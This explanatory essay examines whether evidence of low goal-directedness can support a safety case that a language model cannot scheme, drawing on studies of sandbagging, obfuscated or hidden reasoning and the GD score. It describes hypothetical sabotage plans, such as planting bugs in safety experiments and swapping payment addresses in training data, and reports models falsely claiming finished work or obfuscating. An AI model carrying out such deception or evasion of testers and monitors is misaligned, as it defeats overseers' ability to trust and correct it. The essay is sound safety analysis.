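# How quickly agentic reinforcement learning weakens safety arguments based on low goal-directedness

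## Scheming, goal-directedness and training by outcome

Before an AI company releases a new language model, or lets its own staff use it for sensitive work, regulators or managers may ask the company to show that the model is safe. An AI system would have to pursue a goal steadily to keep deceiving its overseers through a long piece of work. If tests show that the model drifts off its task, stops early or leaves its abilities unused, the company can argue that the model is incapable of this kind of harm. But a model that stops early is also a poor product, so the company trains it further, and much of that training rewards completing long tasks. By the time anyone relies on the test results, the company may have already replaced the model that was tested.

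*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in a safety argument that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it runs) to cause severe harm covertly, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of both. The reviewers objected that the developer would be working to introduce many of the underlying abilities, because they make a model more useful. They wanted the argument to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it. Neither stealth nor situational awareness concerns how strongly a model pursues goals, so the objection applies to arguments from low goal-directedness only by analogy. The analogy is close, and if anything the objection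 is stronger for those arguments, because nearly all customers want a model that finishes the job, while few ask for a stealthy one.

### Scheming

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as AI systems "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". A system's goals are misaligned if they differ from the ones its developers intended; any such goals count, provided they give the system an incentive to hide them. The system acts covertly if it conceals its goals and abilities, behaving well when observed and badly when detection is unlikely. It acts strategically if it carries out a plan of several steps, which may include acquiring resources or reducing oversight, rather than only reacting to events.

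OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives the example of a stock trader who wants to earn as much as possible. In a heavily regulated trade, he can often earn more by breaking the law than by following it, so he breaks it and covers his tracks. If he is good at this, he looks from the outside like a lawful trader with better results than his colleagues. He would be misaligned but not covert if he broke the law openly, and a single clumsy lie about a missed deadline would be concealment but hardly a strategy. Language models already do the equivalent of the clumsy lie when they falsely report that work is finished, which OpenAI counted among the simple deceptions that made up the most common failures in 2025.

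Some earlier writers reserved the word "scheming", or the related term "deceptive alignment", for a strategy that a system follows during its training, while Balesni and colleagues extend it to behaviour that first appears in use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, uses the shorter definition "covert misalignment", which omits the word that matters most here, "strategic". A long plan requires steady pursuit of a goal, but a single covert act does not, so evidence that a model pursues goals badly counts against the strategic part of scheming and does little to rule out a one-off deception. Accordingly, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025) puts the coherent pursuit of a goal first among the requirements for scheming.

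The definition also combines claims that need separate evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper critical of much research on scheming, separates them: AI systems may have goals that diverge from human ones, they may tend to pursue those goals on their own initiative, and they may know of the divergence and use subterfuge to hide it. An experiment can support one of these claims without supporting the others. The paper also distinguishes the propensity to scheme from the capability, and developers' safety arguments divide in much the same way.

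### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in safety-critical industries maintain them from the start of a system's development until they decommission it. For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the developer first say what it wants to deploy and where, then break "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to exclude, such as the model's files leaving the company's server. The developer then argues, for each part of the system, that it will not cause these outcomes. An evaluator, such as a regulator, judges the result.

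An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because it lacks a capability that the harm requires. Clymer and colleagues require that the system be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument is the weaker claim that monitoring and other restrictions would stop the system. A trustworthiness argument is the claim that the system could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. Unlike an inability argument, it requires evidence about the system's dispositions. An inability argument no longer holds once the system gains the missing capability.

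Developers have so far relied mainly on inability arguments because researchers know roughly how to test whether a model can do something, whereas Balesni and colleagues judge the science of showing that a model is aligned too immature to be the main basis of a safety case. Few people expect inability arguments to work indefinitely. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents inability as the likely basis of early safety cases but an unlikely one in the long run, since growing capabilities will eventually cross the thresholds on which the argument depends. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes the same forecast for the narrower danger of AI systems that manipulate people. It is much less clear, and harder to establish, when these arguments will stop working.

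A developer who wants to show that a model lacks an ability has to show that it fails at the relevant tasks, but a capable model can also fail because it was prompted badly. Testers therefore need to bring out the best performance the model can give, which is called elicitation. They may rework the instructions, correct the model's recurrent mistakes, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on worked examples of the task. Clymer and colleagues regard failure after fine-tuning on such examples as strong evidence that the ability is missing.

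Testers also vary the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A bare language model only takes in and produces text, but with a scaffold it can open files, run programs, search the web and look up its own earlier notes. It matters a lot whether a safety case covers the bare model or the model in its scaffold, and Barrett and colleagues could not tell which one Google DeepMind meant. The ambiguity is serious for an argument about persistence, because a scaffold that restates the goal at every turn may supply some of the persistence that the model lacks.

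Unlike poor elicitation, which is the tester's failing, sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by the model. A model might sandbag if a high score would bring restrictions or closer scrutiny. Sandbagging is also a standard example of scheming. In tests of other abilities, a developer may be able to dismiss it by arguing that the model cannot plan such a deception. Balesni and colleagues point out that the developer cannot use this argument in a test for scheming ability, because the test measures the same capabilities that sandbagging requires.

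### Goal-directedness

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". In its standard example, a model has to find the height of a toy block with an instrument that gives slightly different readings each time, and it can take any number of readings. When this is the whole task, the model may take many readings and reach an accurate estimate. When measuring is only the first step in building the tallest possible tower, the same model may take only one or two readings and choose the wrong blocks, even though it is able to measure them accurately.

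Conversely, a model that measures badly but takes every reading that could help is highly goal-directed, even if its tower comes out short. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a model's performance with what it would have achieved by fully using its own capabilities, not with a perfect result. Psychologists draw a similar distinction in people. In one test, subjects try to make words from sets of letters, some of which form no word, and the measure is how long they try before giving up, not how good they are at anagrams.

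Much earlier work on AI treated goal-directedness as success at a task. The two are easy to confuse because an observer sees only that the model failed, not why. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect the limits of a model's capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour. They recommend that researchers examine a model's internal workings as well as its conduct. The cause of failure matters for a safety argument because it affects how easily further training could correct the failure. Training has to build a skill that the model lacks, but if the model has the skill and leaves it unused, training only needs to make it use the skill more often. The latter is probably easier, though how much easier has to be measured.

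It is odd to base an inability argument on low goal-directedness, because goal-directedness is by definition a propensity, or what a model tends to do, while an inability argument concerns what a model can do. A developer may reply that the distinction matters little in practice, since a model that never sustains effort over a long plan will not carry out a long deception, whatever individual abilities it has. This reply has some force for the current model, but less once the model is trained further or someone elicits more from it. The definition also refers to a *given* goal, one that the tester has set, whereas scheming involves goals that the developer never intended. A safety argument therefore has to assume that a model that pursues given goals weakly will also pursue unintended goals weakly.

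Low goal-directedness can also be desirable. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles depend on goal-directedness being partial. It is good to make money, for example, but not by fraud. The stock trader went wrong by pursuing his goal too fully. The researchers also suggest that developers could try to raise their measure of goal-directedness when they want more autonomous systems, and monitor it for safety. A company could therefore have an engineering target of raising the same number that must be low to support its safety case.

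### How training differs from stage to stage

A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict how billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a base model. A base model imitates its training text, which includes many plans by people pursuing goals, so it can write a convincing plan. But nothing in pre-training depends on whether that plan would work.

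Post-training comes next and includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, adjusting the model's internal settings so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In training on human preferences, the reward is based on people's judgements of the model's answers. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a single-step decision, in which the model gives one answer to a prompt and the episode ends. This can make a model more polite or better at following instructions, but it gives the model no practice in recovering from a mistake it made many steps earlier.

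In agentic reinforcement learning, the model earns its reward on tasks that require many actions, using tools or working in some environment, and each action can change what it faces next. To fix a bug in a large program, for example, the model might search the files, form a guess, edit a line, run the program, read an error message and try something else. It sees only part of the situation at any moment and has to find out the rest. Zhang and colleagues list planning, tool use, memory and self-reflection among the abilities this training is meant to instil, and they expect long-horizon behaviour to emerge from it. These aims, as stated by the field's own practitioners, come very close to the goal-directedness that the safety argument needs models to lack.

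The developer must still decide what to reward. An outcome-based reward depends only on the end result of an attempt. If the repaired program passes its tests, the model receives the reward, and if not, it receives nothing, however sensible its steps were. The developer can also reward progress, such as locating the faulty file. Agentic training can use either approach or mix them, so the number of actions and the basis of the reward are separate choices. Combining many actions with an outcome-based reward seems to favour persistence, because an attempt that the model abandons halfway receives nothing, while one that succeeds after several setbacks receives the full reward.

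The reward also doesn't depend on the method used, so a careful fix earns the same as a trick that makes the tests pass without fixing anything. Such training could therefore affect more than one part of scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* warns that systems trained by reinforcement learning are prone to misalignment when the reward captures only part of what the developer wanted.

This is a problem for safety cases because developers keep training models after testing them. They alternate between training and testing before release, and often continue fine-tuning afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

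Anyone who bases a safety case on low goal-directedness therefore has to answer three questions. The first is how fast goal-directedness rises under agentic reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues compared finished models from three companies and did not follow one model through its training, so an answer has to draw partly on proxies, such as the length of the tasks that successive models can complete. The second is how long, in months or in further training, a developer may keep relying on a test it has already run. The third is which events or test results should lead the developer to abandon the argument. Preferably, the developer should name these before it knows how the next model scores.

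## From low goal-directedness to an inability to scheme

These questions matter only if low goal-directedness supports the claim that a model is unable to scheme. To make that inference, a developer would have to defend each of several premises. The inference is plausible at first sight, since a model that will not measure a toy block twice seems unlikely to keep up a deception for weeks.

### Three probabilities

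Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into three probabilities and multiply them:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it will scheme)

"Harm" here means any outcome that the safety case must exclude, at any point in the system's life, including training and use inside the company. Balesni and colleagues doubt that anyone could yet estimate these probabilities accurately, and offer the formula as a way to organise the reasoning. One small factor makes the whole product small. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a model could scheme, the risk could not exceed 1 per cent, however bad the model's goals or weak its safeguards.

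An inability argument about scheming is an argument that P(can scheme) is low. Evidence that the model is aligned lowers the probability that it will scheme if it can. Harm is unlikely if the model is too weak to do serious damage even when nobody tries to stop it, or if monitoring and other controls would stop it.

Goal-directedness is a propensity, so a low level of it would ordinarily bear on whether a model will scheme, not whether it can. The model could scheme but would not keep at it. However, Balesni and colleagues think an argument about what a model will do cannot yet support a safety case. A developer therefore has good reason to present low goal-directedness as something the model *cannot* overcome, and much of the argument depends on whether that description is accurate.

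### Scheming reasoning

To make the ability testable, Balesni and colleagues define *scheming reasoning* as the basic ability to think of scheming as a strategy and carry it out in at least some settings. The definition assumes that the model has a goal and a strong incentive to scheme for it. The model must then be able to recognise that an overseer with opposing goals can affect whether it succeeds, and respond by playing along and biding its time, evading or disabling the oversight, or trying to change what the overseer wants.

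These responses require very different amounts of persistence. To bide its time, a model must keep a goal through a long period in which it does nothing to advance it, whereas evading a single check might take one action. Either would count as scheming reasoning, so a model could be capable of such reasoning without being able to keep a goal for long.

The ability to scheme also takes three forms, which differ in how easily an overseer could detect them. Scheming reasoning is *visible* if a person or another AI reading the model's output would easily notice it, as when the model writes that it intends to deceive someone. It is *obfuscated* if it appears in the output but could escape notice, because the words have unusual meanings or contain a code. It is *hidden* if the model can scheme without producing any output that its overseers see, either because it reasons entirely in its internal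 computations or because nobody monitors its working notes.

For a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it had to complete without getting caught. When the model could write out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task.

A developer may be able to tolerate visible scheming reasoning if someone is reading the output. Balesni and colleagues describe a hypothetical deployment in which the developer can't rely on this. An agent that can do six to eight hours of a research engineer's work prepares data inside an AI company for training other models. The testers fine-tune it on a random half of their scheming tests and score it on the other half. It does well on most of the tests for visible scheming reasoning and shows a basic ability to obfuscate. Because no one will monitor its reasoning all the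 time, the developer cannot claim that it is unable to scheme unnoticed.

### What an inability argument assumes

Testers usually start by listing the capabilities that the harm would require, and may graph how they depend on each other. They write tasks to measure each capability, run the model on the tasks, and combine the results to estimate whether it could cause the harm. Balesni and colleagues identify four assumptions behind this procedure.

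The list of capabilities must be complete. If the testers overlook a capability that opens another route to the harm, the model may fail every test and still be dangerous, and there is no agreed way to establish that nothing is missing. The tasks must cover every capability on the list, or failure on the existing tasks must reliably predict failure on the missing ones. The tasks must also be realistic enough for the results to predict what the model does in use, which is especially hard for long tasks. Finally, elicitation must bring the model close to its best possible performance, unless the testers know how far the observed result falls below it. This condition includes the assumption that the model is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

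A safety argument based on a model's inability to scheme also depends on the assumption that, without scheming reasoning, the model will not cause the harms feared from scheming. This can be false if someone else supplies the plan. For example, researchers have fine-tuned a model to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions, and such a model need not be able to devise the plan itself. Balesni and colleagues therefore suggest separate evidence, such as evidence that strict security has kept anyone from tampering with the training data.

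### The argument in four steps

Applied to goal-directedness, the inability argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To scheme, a model must hold an aim over many steps and against obstacles.
2. This model, even at its best, does not hold an aim in that way.
3. If it did, the tests would have shown it.
4. Therefore the model cannot scheme in this deployment.

The conclusion is limited to one deployment because the same model may have better tools or less supervision elsewhere. Only the words "even at its best" support the step from "does not" in the second premise to "cannot" in the conclusion.

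### Harm that takes few steps

Long schemes seem to require persistence. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* describes a hypothetical model that adds bugs to safety experiments to make them look more successful than they were. The developer notices some of the bugs and takes them for ordinary mistakes. The model also plants harmless code that looks suspicious, so that reviewers stop worrying about code like it. Since the developer often has the model check its own work, the plan would probably fail unless the model kept to it very consistently. A copy that lost sight of the plan while reviewing the code would report the bug.

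Other harms need much less. Balesni and colleagues point out that a short sequence of actions, such as copying out the files of a model that can develop biological weapons, might be enough for a catastrophe. In their imagined deployment, the agent prepares invoices for training another model. It replaces a few of the payment addresses with the address of an account it has created, so that the trained model will later misdirect money. The account's credentials stay in the agent's logs, where later copies of the agent might find them. The scheme could run for months, but the agent does its part within one ordinary piece of work and need do nothing more while it waits.

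A developer can reply that a single covert act is not scheming because it is not strategic. This definition preserves the first premise, but the safety case must still exclude the harm such an act could cause, so the developer needs a separate argument about short actions. Anthropic acknowledged this in its report on Claude Opus 4, where it found its evidence strongly reassuring about harms that require long, highly reliable work without detection, but less reassuring about harms that could result from one-off actions.

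It can also be hard to tell which harms take only a few steps. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it had judged the complexity of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. The number of steps depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought existing systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage if there were none.

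### Goals that vary between deployments

Persistence within a task is different from having the same goals in every task. A model might work all day towards one aim and, in another conversation, towards a different one. Balesni and colleagues expect the most worrying schemers to have goals consistent across interactions, probably because training has fixed them in the model. If a scheming system's goals were not especially consistent, the threat would be confined to particular deployments and would be easier to mitigate. Copies of the model could not rely on one another, and plans that spanned sessions would tend to fail.

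The covert behaviour that testers have seen has been mostly inconsistent. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it mostly reactive and context-dependent in the models it examined, with no evidence that they proactively pursued longer-term misaligned goals. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the later Claude Opus 4.6 similarly distinguishes goals that a model pursues across a wide range of situations from "context-dependent misalignment", in which the model takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of interactions and does nothing elsewhere to further or hide it. Anthropic considered its case against context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker, and noted that sabotage does not always require coherent misaligned goals.

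Inconsistent goals are therefore somewhat reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the deployment in which a dangerous goal appears. A goal that appears only when a model is preparing training data for its successor could still do lasting damage. A low goal-directedness score also does not show that a model's goals are inconsistent, because the tests measure effort within a task and do not compare the model's goals across conversations.

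### Unwilling or unable

A low goal-directedness score alone is weak support for the claim that the model does not hold an aim even at its best. The score is relative to the model's own capabilities, so a low score means that the model had ability it did not use. Everitt and colleagues describe their measure as one of willingness or unwillingness to employ a capability. In one of their tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without doing so, although it could have measured again.

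A low goal-directedness score therefore counts against a developer's argument that its model is unable to scheme. An inability argument requires sufficient elicitation, and a low score is a sign that the test did not bring out everything the model could do. A high score would support the argument better, because if a model uses all its ability and still fails at long tasks, the failure probably reflects a real limit.

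The developer might answer that holding an aim is itself a capability, which the shorter tests do not measure. Someone can be good at every step in building a house and still be unable to see the whole job through. Everitt and colleagues checked some explanations of this sort and found that the models nearly always understood how the small tasks fitted into the large one, and that the longer text did not account for the drop in performance. Because such checks make the score a better measure of willingness, they also make it weaker evidence that the model is unable to scheme.

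A developer could argue more convincingly that an unwillingness nobody can overcome is as good as an inability, but would then have to make a serious attempt to overcome it. Encouraging prompts, which helped only somewhat, are not enough. Fine-tuning the model to persist would be a much better attempt, but Everitt and colleagues left that for later work. If the model still gave up early after such training, the developer would have real evidence that it could not persist. If a few examples were enough to teach it to persist, the premise would be false, even if the released version had never had that training.

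*Lessons from a Chimp* gives the developer some support, arguing that a model that could do harm but has no tendency to do it creates a risk of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is reasonable, but it is an argument about what the model will do, so the developer would need evidence that the model is compliant. An inability argument was attractive because it did not require that evidence.

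### Goals that the tester did not set

Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursue the goal in the prompt. Developers also train goals into their models, and these can compete with the goal in the prompt. A model that has learned to keep its answers short and finish promptly may take few measurements for that reason. Its low score would then reflect strong goal-directedness towards something else. An unintended goal could lower the score in the same way.

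A prompted goal is appropriate in a test of scheming reasoning, though, because the definition covers what a model could do to pursue a goal if it had one. *Lessons from a Chimp* objects to calling a model a schemer when it schemes on instruction, because following instructions is considerably less worrying than forming malign goals unprompted. That objection concerns models that pass the test, but failure can still be informative. If a model fails because it lacks the skill to carry out a covert plan, even when given the goal and told to proceed, it probably could not do so for a goal of its own. If it fails for lack of effort, however, it may try harder for a goal that training has instilled more deeply.

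A model may also misbehave in pursuit of the goal it was given. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but it had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model had actively obfuscated. A model can therefore hide things from its overseers simply to complete a task. For this kind of misconduct, testers are right to measure how strongly the model pursues assigned goals, and a low result would be some reassurance.

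### Persistence from a scaffold

Everitt and colleagues tested models without scaffolds, which can supply persistence from outside, for example by restarting a model when it stops. Anthropic had found Claude Opus 4 unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought it plausible that the same model could reliably complete hour-long software tasks in a very expensive scaffold, such as one that took a vote among a thousand attempts. It did not regard this as strong evidence of danger, because such scaffolds are costly and impractical, and because a model that managed hour-long tasks would probably still be far from capable of serious sabotage. However, the cost of a scaffold can change while the model stays the same, and a safety case that relies on that cost would then have to be revised.

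Withholding the scaffold may not help for long. Balesni and colleagues observe that arguments from a lack of tools become difficult to make as systems grow more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could obtain the tools itself. For instance, an agent that can write and run programs could write one that repeatedly reminds it of its goal.

The developer's argument is stronger when the concern is a secret goal. An ordinary scaffold restates the user's goal, so to keep pursuing a different one, the model would have to write it in its own notes or arrive at it again in each session. Overseers could read the notes, and arriving at the same goal every time would require a consistency across interactions that testers have so far mostly failed to find. But this argument holds only if someone reads the notes and the model cannot disguise them. The developer would therefore also have to show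 that the model is incapable of obfuscated scheming reasoning, which low goal-directedness does not establish.

### Tests that a model could fail on purpose

The tests might not have revealed persistence even if the model had it. Everitt and colleagues did not design their tasks to represent a deception that lasts for days, and the main ones used at most five blocks. They would ideally like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before anyone treats goal-directedness as a robust construct with predictive power.

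A model might also do badly in tests of persistence on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A developer can't rule this out by arguing that the model lacks the persistence to keep up the pretence through a long series of tests, because the developer's reason for thinking it lacks persistence is that it did badly in those tests. Balesni and colleagues reject an argument about tests of scheming ability that is circular in the same way.

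The scoring method gives some protection against deliberate underperformance. If a model underperformed on everything, the estimate of its capabilities would fall along with its results, and its score might hardly change. To appear unmotivated, it would have to do well on the small tasks and badly on the large ones. It would need to tell them apart, but doing badly on the larger task need not be difficult, since taking fewer measurements would be enough.

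Balesni and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the circle. One is to monitor the model for signs that it intends to underperform. Such monitoring is much harder to rely on if the model is capable of obfuscated scheming reasoning, and currently impossible to rely on if it is capable of hidden scheming reasoning. METR raised a related concern that Claude Opus 4 might not put its reasoning about misaligned goals into words, either naturally or because reinforcement learning had taught it not to. Anthropic's training had exerted some pressure in that direction. METR considered significant unverbalized reasoning about misaligned goals unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were so limited.

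The other way is to prevent sandbagging, mainly by fine-tuning the model on examples of the best possible performance on tasks like those in the test. Once it has learned to do well on these, it should find it very hard to feign incompetence on the rest. (Testing at regular intervals of general capability may also expose a suspicious dip in performance.) But in tasks with many steps, like those used to test persistence, the model's own earlier actions can lead it into situations that the examples didn't cover, where it might still sandbag. The examples also have to suit the model. If they all solve physics problems by deriving exact solutions, a model that is better at running simulations will seem weaker than it is. And if the examples come from a model that was already sandbagging, they will teach mediocre work.

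Anthropic also had different kinds of reasons for believing that Claude Opus 4's unreliability was genuine. It had tried hard to train the model to be reliable. It also argued that the model would gain little strategically by faking unreliability, since the company used unreliable models less widely and trusted them with less. Earlier models had shown the same weakness and had improved gradually. METR replied that the training might have focused on short tasks, which would leave the model free to sandbag on long ones. It added that a misaligned model could gain from hiding its abilities, or from misleading researchers about the longer trend, while it waited for a better opportunity. METR considered these issues minor and agreed that the model was unreliable at long tasks.

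The gradual improvement is probably the most persuasive of Anthropic's reasons. It would be misleading only if models had quickly gone from being really unreliable to being reliable and both able and inclined to hide their reliability. But this argument depends on small steps between models, and it would be much weaker after a large increase in training on long tasks.

Arghal and colleagues expect successful behaviour to become weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, since a misaligned system may behave well when that is useful to it. A model's failures are also ambiguous, because it might abandon a task through lack of skill, in pursuit of a competing goal or to look harmless.

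### What is left of the argument

A developer can still argue more narrowly that a particular model, in a particular scaffold, fails at long covert tasks even after fine-tuning for persistence, and that overseers can read the reasoning on which any longer plan would depend. If both claims are true, the model is unlikely to cause harm that requires a long plan, at least in that deployment and without further training. The developer has to deal with short actions separately, probably through controls. The main evidence is now the model's failure at long tasks. The goal-directedness score helps check whether the model was trying, so the developer wants it to be high.

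Even this version has a weakness that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds in AI safety cases generally. They present a system as safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it on deployment. In aerospace, the paper points out, safety comes from engineering decisions throughout development rather than from a test flight that didn't crash. Low goal-directedness, by contrast, is a defect that the company hopes to correct, so it is a strange thing to rely on for safety.

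Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's published safety arguments do not rest on a goal-directedness score. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, bases its argument on the two abilities in its title. Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4 came closer to using goal-directedness. It claimed that the model was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks on complex ones, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across interactions. Anthropic did not consider these general points sufficient on their own, and also examined particular routes to harm one by one. Anthropic's evidence of unreliability included mistakes in simple arithmetic and calls to software functions that did not exist, which suggest a lack of skill more than a lack of effort.

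Anthropic relied less on unreliability in its argument for Claude Opus 4.6. It judged the model very good, though not always reliable, at many kinds of tasks that take a human specialist hours, and its main argument was that the model had no coherent misaligned goals. It still cited limits on the model's ability to carry out complex long-term plans, but mostly to support the claim that safeguards would be adequate. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has since raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

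## What a goal-directedness score measures

A developer who wanted to cite low goal-directedness in a safety case would need to put a number on it. Everitt and colleagues express their comparison of actual with possible performance as a fraction, the GD score:

GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

Each term is an average result over many attempts at a task. *Actual* is the model's average. *Random* is the average from choosing actions at random, included so that the model gets no credit for luck. *Full use* is the highest expected result of any policy (a rule for choosing the next action) with the same level of the relevant capabilities as the model.

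A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that did worse than chance would have a negative score. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated the model's abilities.

Nobody can directly observe how well a model would do on a task if it fully used its capabilities, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it. They divide the task into parts, test the model on each part alone, and calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it did in the separate tests.

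### The block-tower tests

The tests take place in Blocksworld, a simple text environment with toy blocks. The model reads a description of the situation, can reason in writing, and then gives one command, such as to measure or stack a block. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, with all heights equally likely. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, and the model can measure any number of times.

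There are four main tasks. In Information Gathering, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks without knowing their heights in advance. In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. Five blocks can be divided into two towers in fifteen ways. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers. There is a 20 per cent chance that a random action replaces the one the model chose, and a 20 per cent chance that the reply includes an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The Combined Task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

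For Information Gathering, the researchers test only measurement separately. They repeatedly ask the model for the height of a single block and record how far off each answer is. A simulation then takes the true block heights from a run of the main task, adds one of these errors to each, and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The combined true height of those two blocks estimates how tall a tower the model could have built if it had measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only job. The average of 10,000 such simulations gives full use. For the other tasks, the researchers also test how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it evaluates them, whether it selects the best one, and whether it can build an arrangement on request.

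This procedure assumes that the model uses its full capabilities on the small tasks. If it also underuses them when it has only one block to measure, the procedure will underestimate its capabilities and give it too high a goal-directedness score.

Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. The larger models rarely failed to finish, but a developer making an argument about persistence would want to count such failures.

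### Results for eight models

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested three Google models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash), three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two Anthropic models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They ran each model on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds, which fix the block heights and other chance events.

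Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They appeared to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined Task, but the gap was too small for the researchers to be certain. Every model measured each block significantly less often when measuring was part of a larger task, and this was often the reason for a low score.

The GD score differs from ordinary performance, as the results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o show. Both models built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so their GD scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but their GD scores were very high because they built just as well there as when building was the only task.

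The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order also broadly matched two simpler signs of persistence: how readily a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling, and how many measurements it took when it had only one block to measure. The Gemini models were partial exceptions. This consistency suggests that the score reflects a fairly general trait, although all the tests took place in the same block world.

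Prompts had a moderate effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on Information Gathering when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did far worse than it could have with full use of its capabilities.

These models are from early 2025. The researchers also tried reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they act, but couldn't evaluate them systematically because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. This is a serious gap, since developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. Nobody appears to have published GD scores for newer models.

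The nearest equivalent for 2026 models is *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week the models placed an order and wrote down their reasons. They had to infer hidden problems, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, from unreliable signs. The scale resembles the GD score. A simple reordering rule that ignores the signs scores 0, and a statistical program that is given the same signs as the model, plus the true probabilities behind them, scores 1.

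All four models identified between 84 and 88 per cent of the hidden problems, typically within a week. Yet their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two did worse than the simple rule. Newer models can therefore still fail to turn what they know into good results on a long task. But the top of the scale isn't set by the model's own capability, so a low score may reflect poor judgement about what to order. The two lowest-scoring models ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had diagnosed a problem correctly. Judging by their records, they paid more for protection than it was worth, which is a mistake in judgement rather than a lack of effort.

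### A worked example

Suppose a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can from five blocks. Two blocks chosen blindly have an average combined height of 15.0 cm, because a single block averages 7.5 cm. Someone who knew every height exactly would average 17.5 cm. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the model measures well enough to reach 17.0 cm with full use of its capabilities, but actually reaches 16.0 cm. Its goal-directedness score is (16.0 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0), or 0.5.

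| Case | Random (cm) | Full use (cm) | Actual (cm) | GD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 0.5 |
| Training increases effort only | 15.0 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 0.9 |
| Training increases skill, and results improve in proportion | 15.0 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 0.5 |
| Training increases skill, but results stay the same | 15.0 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 0.42 |

If training only makes the model use more of the skill it already has, its towers rise to 16.8 cm and its score to 0.9. If training also teaches the model to measure better, the height it could reach by fully using its skill might rise to 17.4 cm, and the actual height to 16.2 cm. The towers are higher, but the model still achieves only half of the possible improvement over chance, so its score remains 0.5. The score can fall to about 0.42 if the model gains the new skill but doesn't use it.

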